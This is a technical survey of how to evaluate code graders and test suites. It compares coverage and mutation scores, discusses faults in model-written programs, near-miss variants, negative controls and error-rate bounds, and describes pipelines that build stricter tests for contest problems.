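To expose a fault, a test's input must trigger it by making the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and the test's oracle must detect the difference. In the shipping example, any test with an input of 50 triggers the fault. A test that expects a fee of 0 detects it, but one that checks only that the fee is not negative does not.

For a set of faults, this gives two rates:

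triggering rate = faults that at least one test triggers ÷ all faults

detection rate = faults that at least one test both triggers and reports ÷ all faults.

Tests can detect a bug only if their inputs trigger it, so the detection rate can never exceed the triggering rate. The gap between the two rates shows how often the oracles, the checks that compare actual results with expected ones, miss a bug that was triggered. Statement and branch coverage measure only which code the inputs run. If a developer deleted every comparison from a test suite and left the inputs in place, both coverage figures would stay the same.

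### Earlier findings on human-written code

Three studies from 2014 examined how well these measures predict a suite's ability to find faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it caught.

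When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of all mutants caught. Across suites of different sizes, the rank correlation was at least 0.79 in every program, where 1 means that the two always rise together and 0 means no relation, but larger suites both cover more code and catch more mutants. With size held constant, the correlation dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero in the date library Joda Time, while in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Branch coverage and modified condition coverage predicted the share of mutants caught no better than statement coverage did.

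Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants in place of real faults. They could not tell which surviving mutants were equivalent to the original program, so they treated every mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent and excluded it. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) was more favourable to coverage. It compared suites from many projects instead of many suites for one program, and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than the other criteria tested. The two results are compatible because coverage can distinguish a neglected project from a well-tested one even if it cannot distinguish two suites of equal size for the same program.

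*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. It compared 480 pairs of test suites, each pair differing only in whether it included a test that exposes one of the faults. Adding that test raised statement coverage in only 46% of the pairs. In the other 54%, a developer relying on statement coverage would have seen no reason to add it. The mutation score rose in 75% of the pairs.

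Mutation testing also misses some faults. For 27% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault caught no additional mutant. Better mutation tools could fix some of these cases, for example by swapping two arguments of a function. But 17% of all the faults matched no mutant that a tool could reasonably produce, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm. A mutant makes one small change to working code, which can't turn a correct algorithm into a different, incorrect one. This matters for grading because a model that misunderstands a task can also write a coherent program for the wrong problem.

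### Faults in programs written by models

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured bug triggering and detection in a four-stage experiment in which language models wrote both the code and the tests.

1. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) wrote solutions to the tasks in four Python benchmarks. They worked from the original task descriptions and from versions with deliberate defects, such as missing information, and produced 233,300 programs.
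2. The researchers compared each program with the benchmark's reference solution, using the existing tests and extra ones that a model wrote to bring out differences. They classed 73,785 programs as faulty, or 32%.
3. They discarded 43,272 faults that at least a quarter of the tests triggered. From the rest they kept the hardest fault per task for each model, which left 6,066.
4. A model wrote a pool of new tests for each faulty program. The researchers then drew tests at random and kept each one only if it raised the chosen measure, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They built 100 suites in this way for every fault and every measure.

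The first four rows below give the average triggering rate on each benchmark. The overall averages weight the 20 combinations of model and benchmark either equally, as the paper does, or by their published number of faults.

| | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, HumanEval+ | 15.4% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| Triggered, MBPP | 34.1% | 50.0% | 27.2% |
| Triggered, BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
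| Triggered, NaturalCodeBench | 42.1% | 43.5% | 38.6% |
| **Triggered, all combinations equal** | 32.9% | 38.9% | 32.2% |
| **Triggered, weighted by faults** | 37.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |
| **Detected, all combinations equal** | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| **Detected, weighted by faults** | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

Suites that matched the best available coverage triggered about a third of the hard faults and detected 1% to 2%. Branch coverage had the highest average triggering rate under either weighting. Mutation testing had the highest average detection rate only when results were weighted by number of faults, and then by half a percentage point. These averages do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that mutation testing is marginally better than coverage at both triggering and detecting faults. Most differences in individual comparisons were small, and on some benchmarks suites chosen by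 coverage triggered hardly more faults than the same number of random tests.

The detection rate is so low largely because the model that wrote the tests was given faulty code and tended to record what the program did as the expected result. Hamidi and colleagues therefore kept the inputs from the tests that triggered a fault and had a model write new expected results from the task description, with the code hidden. Average detection by the mutation-based suites rose from 1.8% to about 8.5%. The largest gain was on GPT-5-mini's BigCodeBench faults, from 1% to 28.6%.

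For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, detection did not change in any of the 20 combinations. The paper's explanation is that new expected results do not change a test's inputs. That would explain why coverage stayed the same, but not why detection did, because detection depends directly on the expected results. The gain from hiding the code is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

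These rates don't apply to model-written faults in general. The study removed 59% of the faults because they were easy to trigger, and about 16% of all faults made nearly every test behave differently. The study also counted any difference from the reference solution as a fault, so some of the remaining "faults" may be reasonable readings of a deliberately incomplete description.

Hamidi and colleagues also conclude that models make different mistakes from people, because mutants resemble human faults but do not seem to resemble the models' faults. The comparison is uneven because Hamidi and colleagues kept the hardest fault they could find for each task, whereas Just and colleagues did not select theirs for difficulty.

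The detection figures apply best to a coding agent that tests its own work. A benchmark's tests usually take their expected results from a reference solution or from developers who know the intended behaviour, so the triggering rates better indicate what such a grader might miss. Even with perfect oracles, these suites would have missed most of the hard faults.

### Whether higher scores mean more bugs found

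Hamidi and colleagues compared suites that all had the highest available score, so their results do not show whether suites with higher coverage find more bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined that question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* by repeating the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes, and a later study of mutants, with tests written by models. They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that pairs each faulty method with its corrected version. Eleven models, two of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote 101,123 tests, once with the correct version of each method in the prompt and once with the faulty version. A suite found a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the correct version and failed on the faulty one.

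| Measure, and the code the model saw | Correlation with bugs found, between models | Within one model |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage, correct code | 0.86 | weak |
| Statement coverage, correct code | 0.62 | weak |
| Mutation score, correct code | 0.86 | weak |
| Any coverage measure, faulty code | weak | weak |

When the prompt contained correct code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores tended to find more bugs, even when every suite had the same number of tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suite size matters less here than in a 2014 study because a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, whereas the 2014 study fixed the sizes arbitrarily. The comparison between models rests on only 13 data points, one for each model setting, and all the code is Java. Within a single model's output, coverage did little to predict which groups of suites would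 find more bugs.

With faulty code in the prompt, the relation disappeared even between models. One method, for example, should treat two pieces of text as equal when their characters match, even if the program stores them as different types. The faulty version returns false for such a pair. A model given the correct version wrote a test that expects true, but when given the faulty version, it wrote a test with the same input that expects false. Both tests reach the relevant code, so coverage cannot distinguish them.

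Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the faulty versions, because mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the program before it is mutated. Tests that expose the bug fail on the faulty version, so a tool would have to discard them, including the correct test at 50 in the shipping example.

These measures are therefore best suited to comparing models as test writers. A benchmark designer must instead decide whether one suite is good enough for one task, and neither study supports using a high score for that.

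### When a coverage figure is useful

Low coverage is better evidence that a test suite is weak than high coverage is that it is strong. If no test runs a statement that some allowed input would reach, almost any error in that statement would go undetected. A coverage tool shows where these gaps are, but high coverage rules out only gaps of this kind. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested code and advise against setting a fixed percentage as a target.

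For grading, it also matters whether the tool measures coverage on the reference solution or on the submission. In the earlier example of a submission that doubles its input only below 1,000, a single test covers the whole reference solution, but no test with an input below 1,000 reaches the submission's second branch. Measuring coverage on the submission would reveal the untested branch. Some methods for strengthening repository tests use coverage this way to decide where to add tests.

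A surviving mutant can be as informative as an unexecuted line if it is not equivalent to the original, and designers can have language models write mutants that look more like real mistakes. But neither coverage nor mutation score can be used to detect false negatives. The scikit-learn test that requires an exact warning message catches any mutant that changes the wording, so it can raise the suite's mutation score while failing correct submissions.

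## Testing a grader with almost-correct solutions

A more direct check than coverage or mutation score is to run the grader on solutions already labelled correct or wrong, then count how many wrong ones it passes and how many correct ones it fails. Near-miss solutions, which break one requirement of the task and meet all the others, are more informative than wildly wrong ones, because almost any grader fails a program that crashes. The method needs only the grader's verdicts, so it works for test suites, state checks and model judges.

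### The procedure

1. Take a reference solution that a person has checked against the task description.
2. List the requirements one by one, including boundary cases and anything the solution must leave unchanged.
3. For each requirement, write at least one variant that breaks it and keeps the rest. If a variant breaks two requirements, a fail doesn't reveal which of them the grader checks.
4. Write several correct variants that work differently from the reference solution, for example with another algorithm.
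5. Label every variant without using the grader. For each wrong one, record an input on which its result violates the task description.
6. Run the grader on all the variants.
7. Report the share of wrong variants that the grader fails (the true negative rate) and the share of correct variants that it passes (the true positive rate).

A change that improves one of these rates can worsen the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes extra tests for 257 programming problems that cut the mean false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of the problems, the stricter tests also failed some solutions that had counted as correct, which a developer who checked only wrong solutions would have missed. Loosening a strict test can let wrong solutions pass, so *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recommends checking any repair for both kinds of error.

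The reference solution alone is not enough to represent correct work. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that a larger set of correct programs filtered out more of the generated tests, and it settled on eight programs per problem. These came from the faster solutions, because slow ones timed out on demanding but valid tests and made the tests look faulty.

### A median function as an example

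Suppose the task is to return the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The median is the middle value in sorted order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. This is the reference solution:

```
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The grader has three tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [1, 3, 5, 7] should give 4. Together they run every statement and both branches of the reference solution, so coverage is 100%. Four near-miss variants give these results:

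| Variant | [1, 2, 3] | [5] | [1, 3, 5, 7] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not sort the list | 2 | 5 | 4 | pass |
| Uses integer division, which rounds the mean down | 2 | 5 | 4 | pass |
| Returns the lower middle element of an even list | 2 | 5 | 3 | fail |
| Returns the upper middle element of an even list | 2 | 5 | 5 | fail |

The true negative rate is 50% because the grader rejects only two of the four incorrect variants. It passes the variant that does not sort because every test list is already in ascending order, and it passes the variant that uses integer division because the mean of 3 and 5 is a whole number. Two more tests catch both variants. The median of [3, 1, 2] is 2, but the variant that does not sort returns 1. The median of [1, 2] is 1.5, but integer division gives 1. With all five tests, the grader rejects all four variants.

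One correct variant of the median function always averages two middle elements, even for an odd-length list, where both are the same element. For [1, 2, 3] it returns 2.0 instead of 2, so it would pass a test that compares numbers but fail one that compares printed text.

Another variant sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy. It always returns the right median, so it passes all five tests. But a program that keeps temperature readings in the order they arrived would lose that order when it called this function. Nobody can label this variant correct or incorrect until the task description specifies whether the function may change its input.

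In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) checked the hidden tests for four small Python tasks with 16 deliberately broken programs. The tests caught 15 but missed one that sorted the caller's list in place, because the only test meant to catch this used a list that was already sorted. Gozel then compared every hidden test with the task description and found that the description did not require the function to leave its input unchanged. Gozel recorded the program as a miss, but it was not wrong under the written task. The comparison also revealed a test on another task that required a type error the description did not mention.

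### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a grader passes a fraction *f* of all wrong variants of some kind, so *f* is its false positive rate on them. The chance that it rejects all *n* variants drawn at random is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If it does reject all *n*, the 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That bound is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

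| Wrong variants, all failed by the grader | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A grader that rejects all 30 wrong variants in a test may still pass nearly one wrong variant in ten overall. If it passes one of the 30, the upper bound on that rate rises to about 15%. The same calculation with correct variants gives a bound on the false negative rate.

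The calculation assumes that the variants are a random sample and that the designer has not used them to improve the grader. The five median tests violate the second assumption, since two of them were added only to catch particular variants. Their score of four out of four confirms the repair but is weak evidence that they would catch a fifth variant. To get an estimate, a designer has to set some variants aside before changing any tests. Variants of one task also tend to pass or fail together, so 30 variants of a single function provide much less information about a whole benchmark than one variant from each of 30 tasks.

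### Using variants to choose the tests

Deliberate errors can also help build a grader. In 2020 the usual grader for text-to-SQL systems either compared the text of two queries or ran both on a single database. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) set out to find a small set of databases, on at least one of which almost any wrong query would give a different result from the reference query. They had to choose the databases without seeing the systems' queries, so they guided their choice with "neighbour queries", each of which changes one thing in the reference query.

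For example, a reference query might select people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice". One neighbour selects people over 34 instead, another replaces "Alice" with "Bob", and another drops a condition. To distinguish the reference query from all its neighbours, the databases must include people younger than 34, exactly 34 and older than 34.

Zhong and colleagues wrote an average of 94 neighbours for each of 1,034 reference queries and generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout. They kept a database only if it distinguished the reference query from a neighbour that the databases already kept had missed, which left an average of 42 databases per query. The benchmark's original database failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their reference queries. The 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%, and most of the rest were equivalent to the reference query.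 The researchers also checked by hand 100 queries that the benchmark's official text-based grader had failed and their own grader had passed, and all 100 were correct.

In *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, Challen and Nordick (2025) use mutants to decide how many tests are enough. Their system, Questioner, grades beginners' Java and Kotlin programs. The instructor supplies a description and a reference solution. Questioner then runs the reference solution and each submission on the same random inputs and compares the results.

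In one problem, students write a function that decides whether three integers are strictly increasing. There are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, far too many to try. Questioner makes nine mutants of the reference solution and works through a fixed random sequence of inputs until each mutant has given a wrong result at least once. That takes 21 inputs, so the grader for this problem uses 21. One mutant accepts equal values in the first two positions, so the 21 must include a case where those two numbers are equal.

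If a mutant survives up to a set limit, the instructor has to examine it. If the mutant is equivalent to the reference solution, the instructor tells Questioner to ignore it. In other cases the inputs are inadequate. For example, if a function returns true only for 88 and 888, random integers will hardly ever include those values, so the instructor adds them by hand.

A University of Illinois programming course has built up 771 Questioner problems, and its staff have never had to drop a quiz question because of inaccurate grading. This record is better evidence about false negatives than about false positives because, as Challen and Nordick observe, students protest more loudly when a grader rejects work they consider correct than when it accepts wrong work. For instance, Questioner would probably pass a function that adds one to every number except 960,950, because no simple mutant would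 lead it to try that input.

### Mutants written with the tests in view

Rule-based tools such as Questioner's produce many mutants that almost any test would catch. A language model can instead read the existing tests and write a wrong program that passes them. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much seeing the tests helps. They gave five models correct solutions to problems from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and asked for one subtle bug in each. In one condition, they also included the benchmark's own tests in the prompt (an average of 7.7 per HumanEval problem and three per MBPP problem) and told the model to find something the tests didn't check, plan a small change, and reason through each test to make sure the mutant would pass.

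A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the benchmark's own tests but failed at least one in EvalPlus, a much larger collection of tests for the same problems. These are the results for the best model and for a rule-based tool:

| Source of mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests in the prompt | 144 of 164 (88%) | 299 of 378 (79%) |
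| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tests in the prompt | 20 of 164 (12%) | 87 of 378 (23%) |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 126 of 2,841 (4%) | 195 of 3,427 (6%) |

All five models produced more verified faults when they could see the tests. The weakest, GPT 4.1 Mini, went from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval. A typical fault failed a similar share of the EvalPlus tests in either condition, so individual faults were no subtler. Running the mutants and reporting the outcome to the model made up for much of the difference. With up to two retries of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 83.5% on HumanEval without the tests in its prompt and 98.2% with them.

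These percentages show how easily a model can find a gap in the tests, not how often wrong programs pass. For at least 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems, some wrong program passes all the benchmark's own tests. The input on which each of these programs fails is already known, so a designer can add it as a new test.

### Negative controls

An easier check uses work that is almost certain to be wrong. Researchers call this a negative control, after the laboratory practice of testing a sample that should give no reaction. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) used three kinds of negative control in *AfterVibe*. AfterVibe is a system from Meta that turns a programmer's session with a coding assistant into a written specification. A second agent rebuilds the code from the specification alone, and automated graders judge the result.

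The controls tested two of these graders. The checklist grader is a model that answers questions about behaviour, such as whether the program counts a failed read separately from a failed deletion. It had an average of 10.5 questions per task. The test grader repeats commands that the programmer ran during the session, an average of 1.5 per task, and adapts them to small differences such as a renamed function. Both graders judged the programmer's accepted code and three worse alternatives:

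| Code | Tasks | Passed by the checklist grader | Passed by the test grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accepted change | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| The change with about half of its edits removed | 66 | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| The code before the change | 69 | 0% | 58.0% |
| Accepted code from a different task | 70 | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The test grader passed more than half of the code from unrelated tasks. Many of its commands only build the program or run older tests, so they succeed on any code that compiles. They are like SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests without the fail-to-pass tests that check the requested change. The checklist grader passed only one of 70 unrelated changes.

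That result is less impressive than it looks, because code from another task is nowhere near correct. The half-removed changes are closer to correct, and the checklist grader passed 31 of the 66 (47%). Some of these passes may have been right. A language model chose which edits to remove, and if it removed only tidying or comments, the remaining code would still complete the task. Until someone labels each of the 66 changes, 47% is only a rough estimate of the false positive rate on incomplete work.

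The top row is 100% by construction, because Paltenghi and Chandra kept only tasks on which both graders passed the accepted code. Before that selection, the graders had given complete verdicts on 81 tasks, and both passed 72 (89%). None of the nine failures was caused by a fault in the code. In four cases, for example, the commands relied on software missing from the grading environment.

Negative controls are worth running because they take little work. Every repository task already includes the code from before the change, which can serve as a control, and Questioner routinely checks that the starter code it gives students fails. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) applies the wrong-task control to agents that use tools, grading a correct run of one task with another task's grader.

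### Why the results do not carry over to real submissions

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of variants that the designer sampled. For HumanEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 163 mutants that were demonstrably wrong when it was not shown the benchmark's tests, and those tests passed 20 of them (12%). It wrote 148 such mutants when the tests were in its prompt, and the tests passed 144 (97%). The grader was the same in both cases, so its false positive rate depends heavily on how the wrong programs are generated.

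The SQL study allows a comparison between artificial errors and real ones. The benchmark's original database let through 5% of the neighbour queries. When Zhong and colleagues graded the output of 21 text-to-SQL systems, relying on that database alone raised measured accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points. If a system gets 60% of its queries right, 6.5 points is 16% of its wrong queries, so real errors would have escaped about three times as often as the artificial ones.

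*ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its grader with both correct and almost-correct solutions. In this benchmark, agents modify or build websites, and a program runs 19 checks in a browser. A task enters the benchmark only if its reference solution passes every check and a plausible wrong version fails. A wrong version might have a button that looks right but does nothing, or a layout that is too wide for one screen size. All 479 reference solutions passed and all 479 wrong versions failed, because the entry rule required it. The result therefore doesn't show that the grader's false positive rate is below 1%, as it would if the wrong versions were a random sample.

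They then audited individual checks from real runs. A separate automatic rater and a language model that could not see the grader's code agreed on the right result in 338 cases. Compared with those labels, 4.4% of the grader's passes and 19.0% of its fails were wrong. Both shares correspond to 12 errors:

| | Check passed | Check failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have passed | 263 | 12 | 275 |
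| Should have failed | 12 | 51 | 63 |

The false positive rate was therefore 12 out of 63, or 19%, and the false negative rate was 12 out of 275, or 4.4%. The published percentages are reversed, with 4.4% for false positives and 19% for false negatives, because they are shares of the grader's verdicts. The error rate for whole submissions could be quite different, since a wrong website fails if any one of the 19 checks does. The test on prepared versions, where the grader had a perfect record, revealed neither kind of error.

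Near-miss variants differ from real errors in ways that can make them easier to catch. A designer can only break requirements that someone has listed, while a model may miss one that nobody wrote down. A variant also keeps most of the reference solution's structure, so tests that exercise the reference solution are likely to reach the changed line. A model's own program may have branches that the reference solution lacks, and those tests may not reach them. Hamidi and colleagues collected hard faults that show a gap of this kind. Test suites built to catch ordinary mutants failed to trigger most of these faults.

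A grader can also do better on real errors than on almost-correct solutions, because many real errors are blatant, like the easy faults that the same study set aside. A grader that accepts some almost-correct solutions may still reject nearly all of the blatantly wrong ones. A wrong variant that passes proves that the grader has a gap, but estimating how many real submissions wrongly pass because of that gap requires a labelled sample of them.

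### Where the labels come from

The procedure seems circular, because labelling a variant correct or wrong is itself grading, and anyone who could do it reliably would apparently not need the grader under test.

Labelling a variant of a correct solution is easier than grading an unknown program, because the person who wrote the variant knows what changed. Someone who deletes the sorting step from a correct median function knows which line is missing and which requirement depends on it, while a grader has to work this out from the program. Knowing the edit is not always enough to label the variant correctly, because some edits are harmless and no algorithm can identify all of them.

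A concrete failing input removes that doubt. Given the list [1, 2], the integer-division variant returns 1, but the median is 1.5. A person can check this by hand, so the label doesn't depend on another program. Working out the expected answer from the task description is safer than copying it from the reference solution, which may be wrong, as many of BIRD's reference queries were.

No single input can show that a variant is correct, so that label has to rest on a proof, a rewrite known to preserve behaviour, or careful reading. This makes labels for correct work less certain than labels for wrong work, and it makes measured false negative rates less certain too. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had passed before, but also failed three that had been labelled correct. Manual inspection showed that those three were mislabelled.

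Human review can catch mistakes that automatic labelling leaves behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 65 mutants that passed both the benchmarks' own tests and EvalPlus, and one of Kiele and colleagues read them all:

| Finding | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Real bug that EvalPlus missed | 49 |
| Equivalent to the original on every allowed input | 9 |
| Task description too vague to decide | 7 |

If the researchers had relied on EvalPlus to label these programs, they would have counted 49 wrong ones as correct. The vague cases resemble the median function that sorts its caller's list. One task asks for a function that merges three dictionaries but doesn't say which value to keep when the same key appears twice. The sensible course is to clarify the task or leave such variants out of the count. Only one person labelled the 65, so another reader might have divided them somewhat differently.

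Review on this scale is practical because a set of variants needs labels only once, whereas the grader may issue many thousands of verdicts. Reviewers can start with the cases where the label and the grader disagree, provided they don't assume that the grader is right. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which agents revive old software or rebuild engineering programs from specifications. They logged 28 faults in their own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

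Two of the checks that Liu and colleagues recommend amount to deliberately writing variants. The first is to create a correct variant by implementing the method that the specification prescribes, then see whether it can reach the passing threshold. The second came from a fluid-dynamics task whose grader accepted an error figure reported by the submission without checking it. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could evaluate formulas printed in the specification, report its own error as zero and, once someone renamed one output field, pass in full. The remedy is for the grader to recompute such figures from the submitted files.

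## Building stricter test suites for short programs

Programming contest websites such as Codeforces publish short, self-contained problems. The website's grading program, called an online judge, runs each submission against tests and records a verdict. Researchers need to build new test suites because the websites keep most of their tests secret. They have collected millions of submissions with their verdicts, and can measure a new suite's TPR and TNR directly by running it on these submissions and using the verdicts as labels.

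### Early estimates of wrong passes

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked by hand how many passing programs were correct. From each dataset, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing solution to each.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
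| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | mostly no time limits |
| CodeContests, before new tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after new tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which the paper calls a false positive rate, is the share of passing solutions that are wrong, or one minus precision. It also depends on the number of attempts. The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. The 4% figure is two wrong solutions out of 50, so the 95% upper bound is about 12%.

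The researchers created new tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests, so the improvement didn't come from the new tests alone. Many inefficient programs still passed the tests. Of the 50 solutions, 21 gave correct answers but would have exceeded the contest's time or memory limits.

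*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT read each reference solution and wrote about 30 varied inputs, and a program then altered these to make about 1,000 more. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The output happened to be sorted for HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

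GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because 20 of its 145 passing solutions failed the new tests. Phind-CodeLlama went from 1.9 points behind ChatGPT to 3.7 points ahead.

Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built small suites by adding a few of the new tests to the original ones, chosen in three different ways:

| Tests added to the original suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
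|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to match the full suite's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per problem, chosen because they caught real mistakes, accounted for most of the drop, while tests chosen for coverage accounted for only a fifth.

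### The parts of a modern pipeline

Newer systems have a language model write programs that produce and check the tests. Suppose a problem lists tasks, some of which depend on others, and asks for an order in which every task comes after those it depends on. Its tests need four parts.

| Part | Job | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Produces inputs, including large and awkward ones | Wrong or slow programs pass |
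| Validator | Rejects inputs that break the problem's rules | Correct programs fail |
| Reference solution | Supplies the expected output | Both kinds |
| Checker | Decides whether an output is acceptable | Correct programs fail when several answers are right |

A model can write a ten-line input directly, but not a network with a million points, so it writes a generator, a program that produces one. Large inputs may still fail to expose a slow solution. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every point in a tree, a network that branches out from a root, to that root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, the paths are short and the program needs roughly a million steps, but if the points form a single chain, it needs about 5 billion. Random inputs would hardly ever include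 such a chain, so *HARDTESTGEN* has a model first describe flawed solutions and then write generators for inputs that would defeat them.

A validator is a program that checks whether a test input follows the problem's rules. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to complete tasks, but a test input says that A depends on B and B depends on A. No valid order exists, so a correct program may crash, run forever or print something arbitrary, and it fails the test whatever the expected output is. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran model-written validators on 1.18 million generated tests from CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. That share is an estimate, because validators can be wrong. Each one was tried on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which reveals a validator that is too strict but not one that omits a rule. *VeriContest* (2026) instead requires a machine-checked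 proof that all of a generator's inputs satisfy a precondition verified by experts.

A faulty reference solution can fail correct programs and pass programs that repeat its mistake. While building EvalPlus, Liu et al. found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. Contest problems offer some protection because they usually have many accepted solutions. He et al. run up to eight per problem and accept the outputs if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

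Problems with more than one correct answer need a checker, a program that tests whether an answer is valid. For example, ten tasks that don't depend on one another have 3,628,800 valid orders, so a test that compares a submission's answer with one stored order would fail nearly every correct program. A checker reads the input and confirms that each task comes after those it depends on. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer, according to Wang and colleagues. Other problems need a checker that tolerates small rounding errors or extra spaces.

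Validators and checkers are graders themselves, so developers can test them with deliberately tricky cases. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) have a model look for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and legal ones that it rejects, then for wrong outputs that the checker accepts and right ones that it rejects. Each error the model finds leads to a repair. A person had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, usually because the check was itself a hard problem, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

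### CodeContests+ and its 1.72 million submissions

Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests in CodeContests with tests from such a pipeline. To compare the old and new suites, they took a total of 1.72 million submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong ones for each of 10,166 problems.

The old tests' main fault was failing correct submissions. On more than 4,000 problems, or 39%, they passed at most 10% of the correct submissions (the true positive rate, TPR) and failed at least 90% of the wrong ones (the true negative rate, TNR). These suites would look excellent on TNR alone, but they failed nearly everything. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to illegal inputs and missing checkers. With about 98 new tests per problem, close to the original number, nearly twice as many problems reached a given threshold on both TPR and TNR as with the old tests. With only 25 new tests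 per problem, the increase was still over 80%.

They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using either the original tests or the new ones, with a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the model averaged 62.2% when trained with the original tests and 63.7% with the new ones. The gain was largest on medium-difficulty problems, from 78.6% to 81.2%. The new training set contained only problems on which both TPR and TNR were at least 90%, so problem selection may explain part of this modest gain.

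### HardTests and the source of the submissions

HardTests is a dataset of 26,600 problems that He and colleagues built with their pipeline. They report that its tests beat existing ones by an average of 11.2 percentage points in precision and 11.0 in recall (another name for TPR). The table compares HardTests with TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly.

| Source of the programs | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests | Recall, TACO | Recall, HardTests |
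|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all problems | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | 17.8% | 55.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, all problems | 87.8% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

HardTests has its greatest advantage in precision over TACO when a weak model attempts hard problems, where few programs are correct. For programs written by people, its precision is slightly lower than TACO's. Slowness caused 30.0% of the models' failures but only 14.9% of people's, and the large inputs in HardTests are especially good at catching slow programs.

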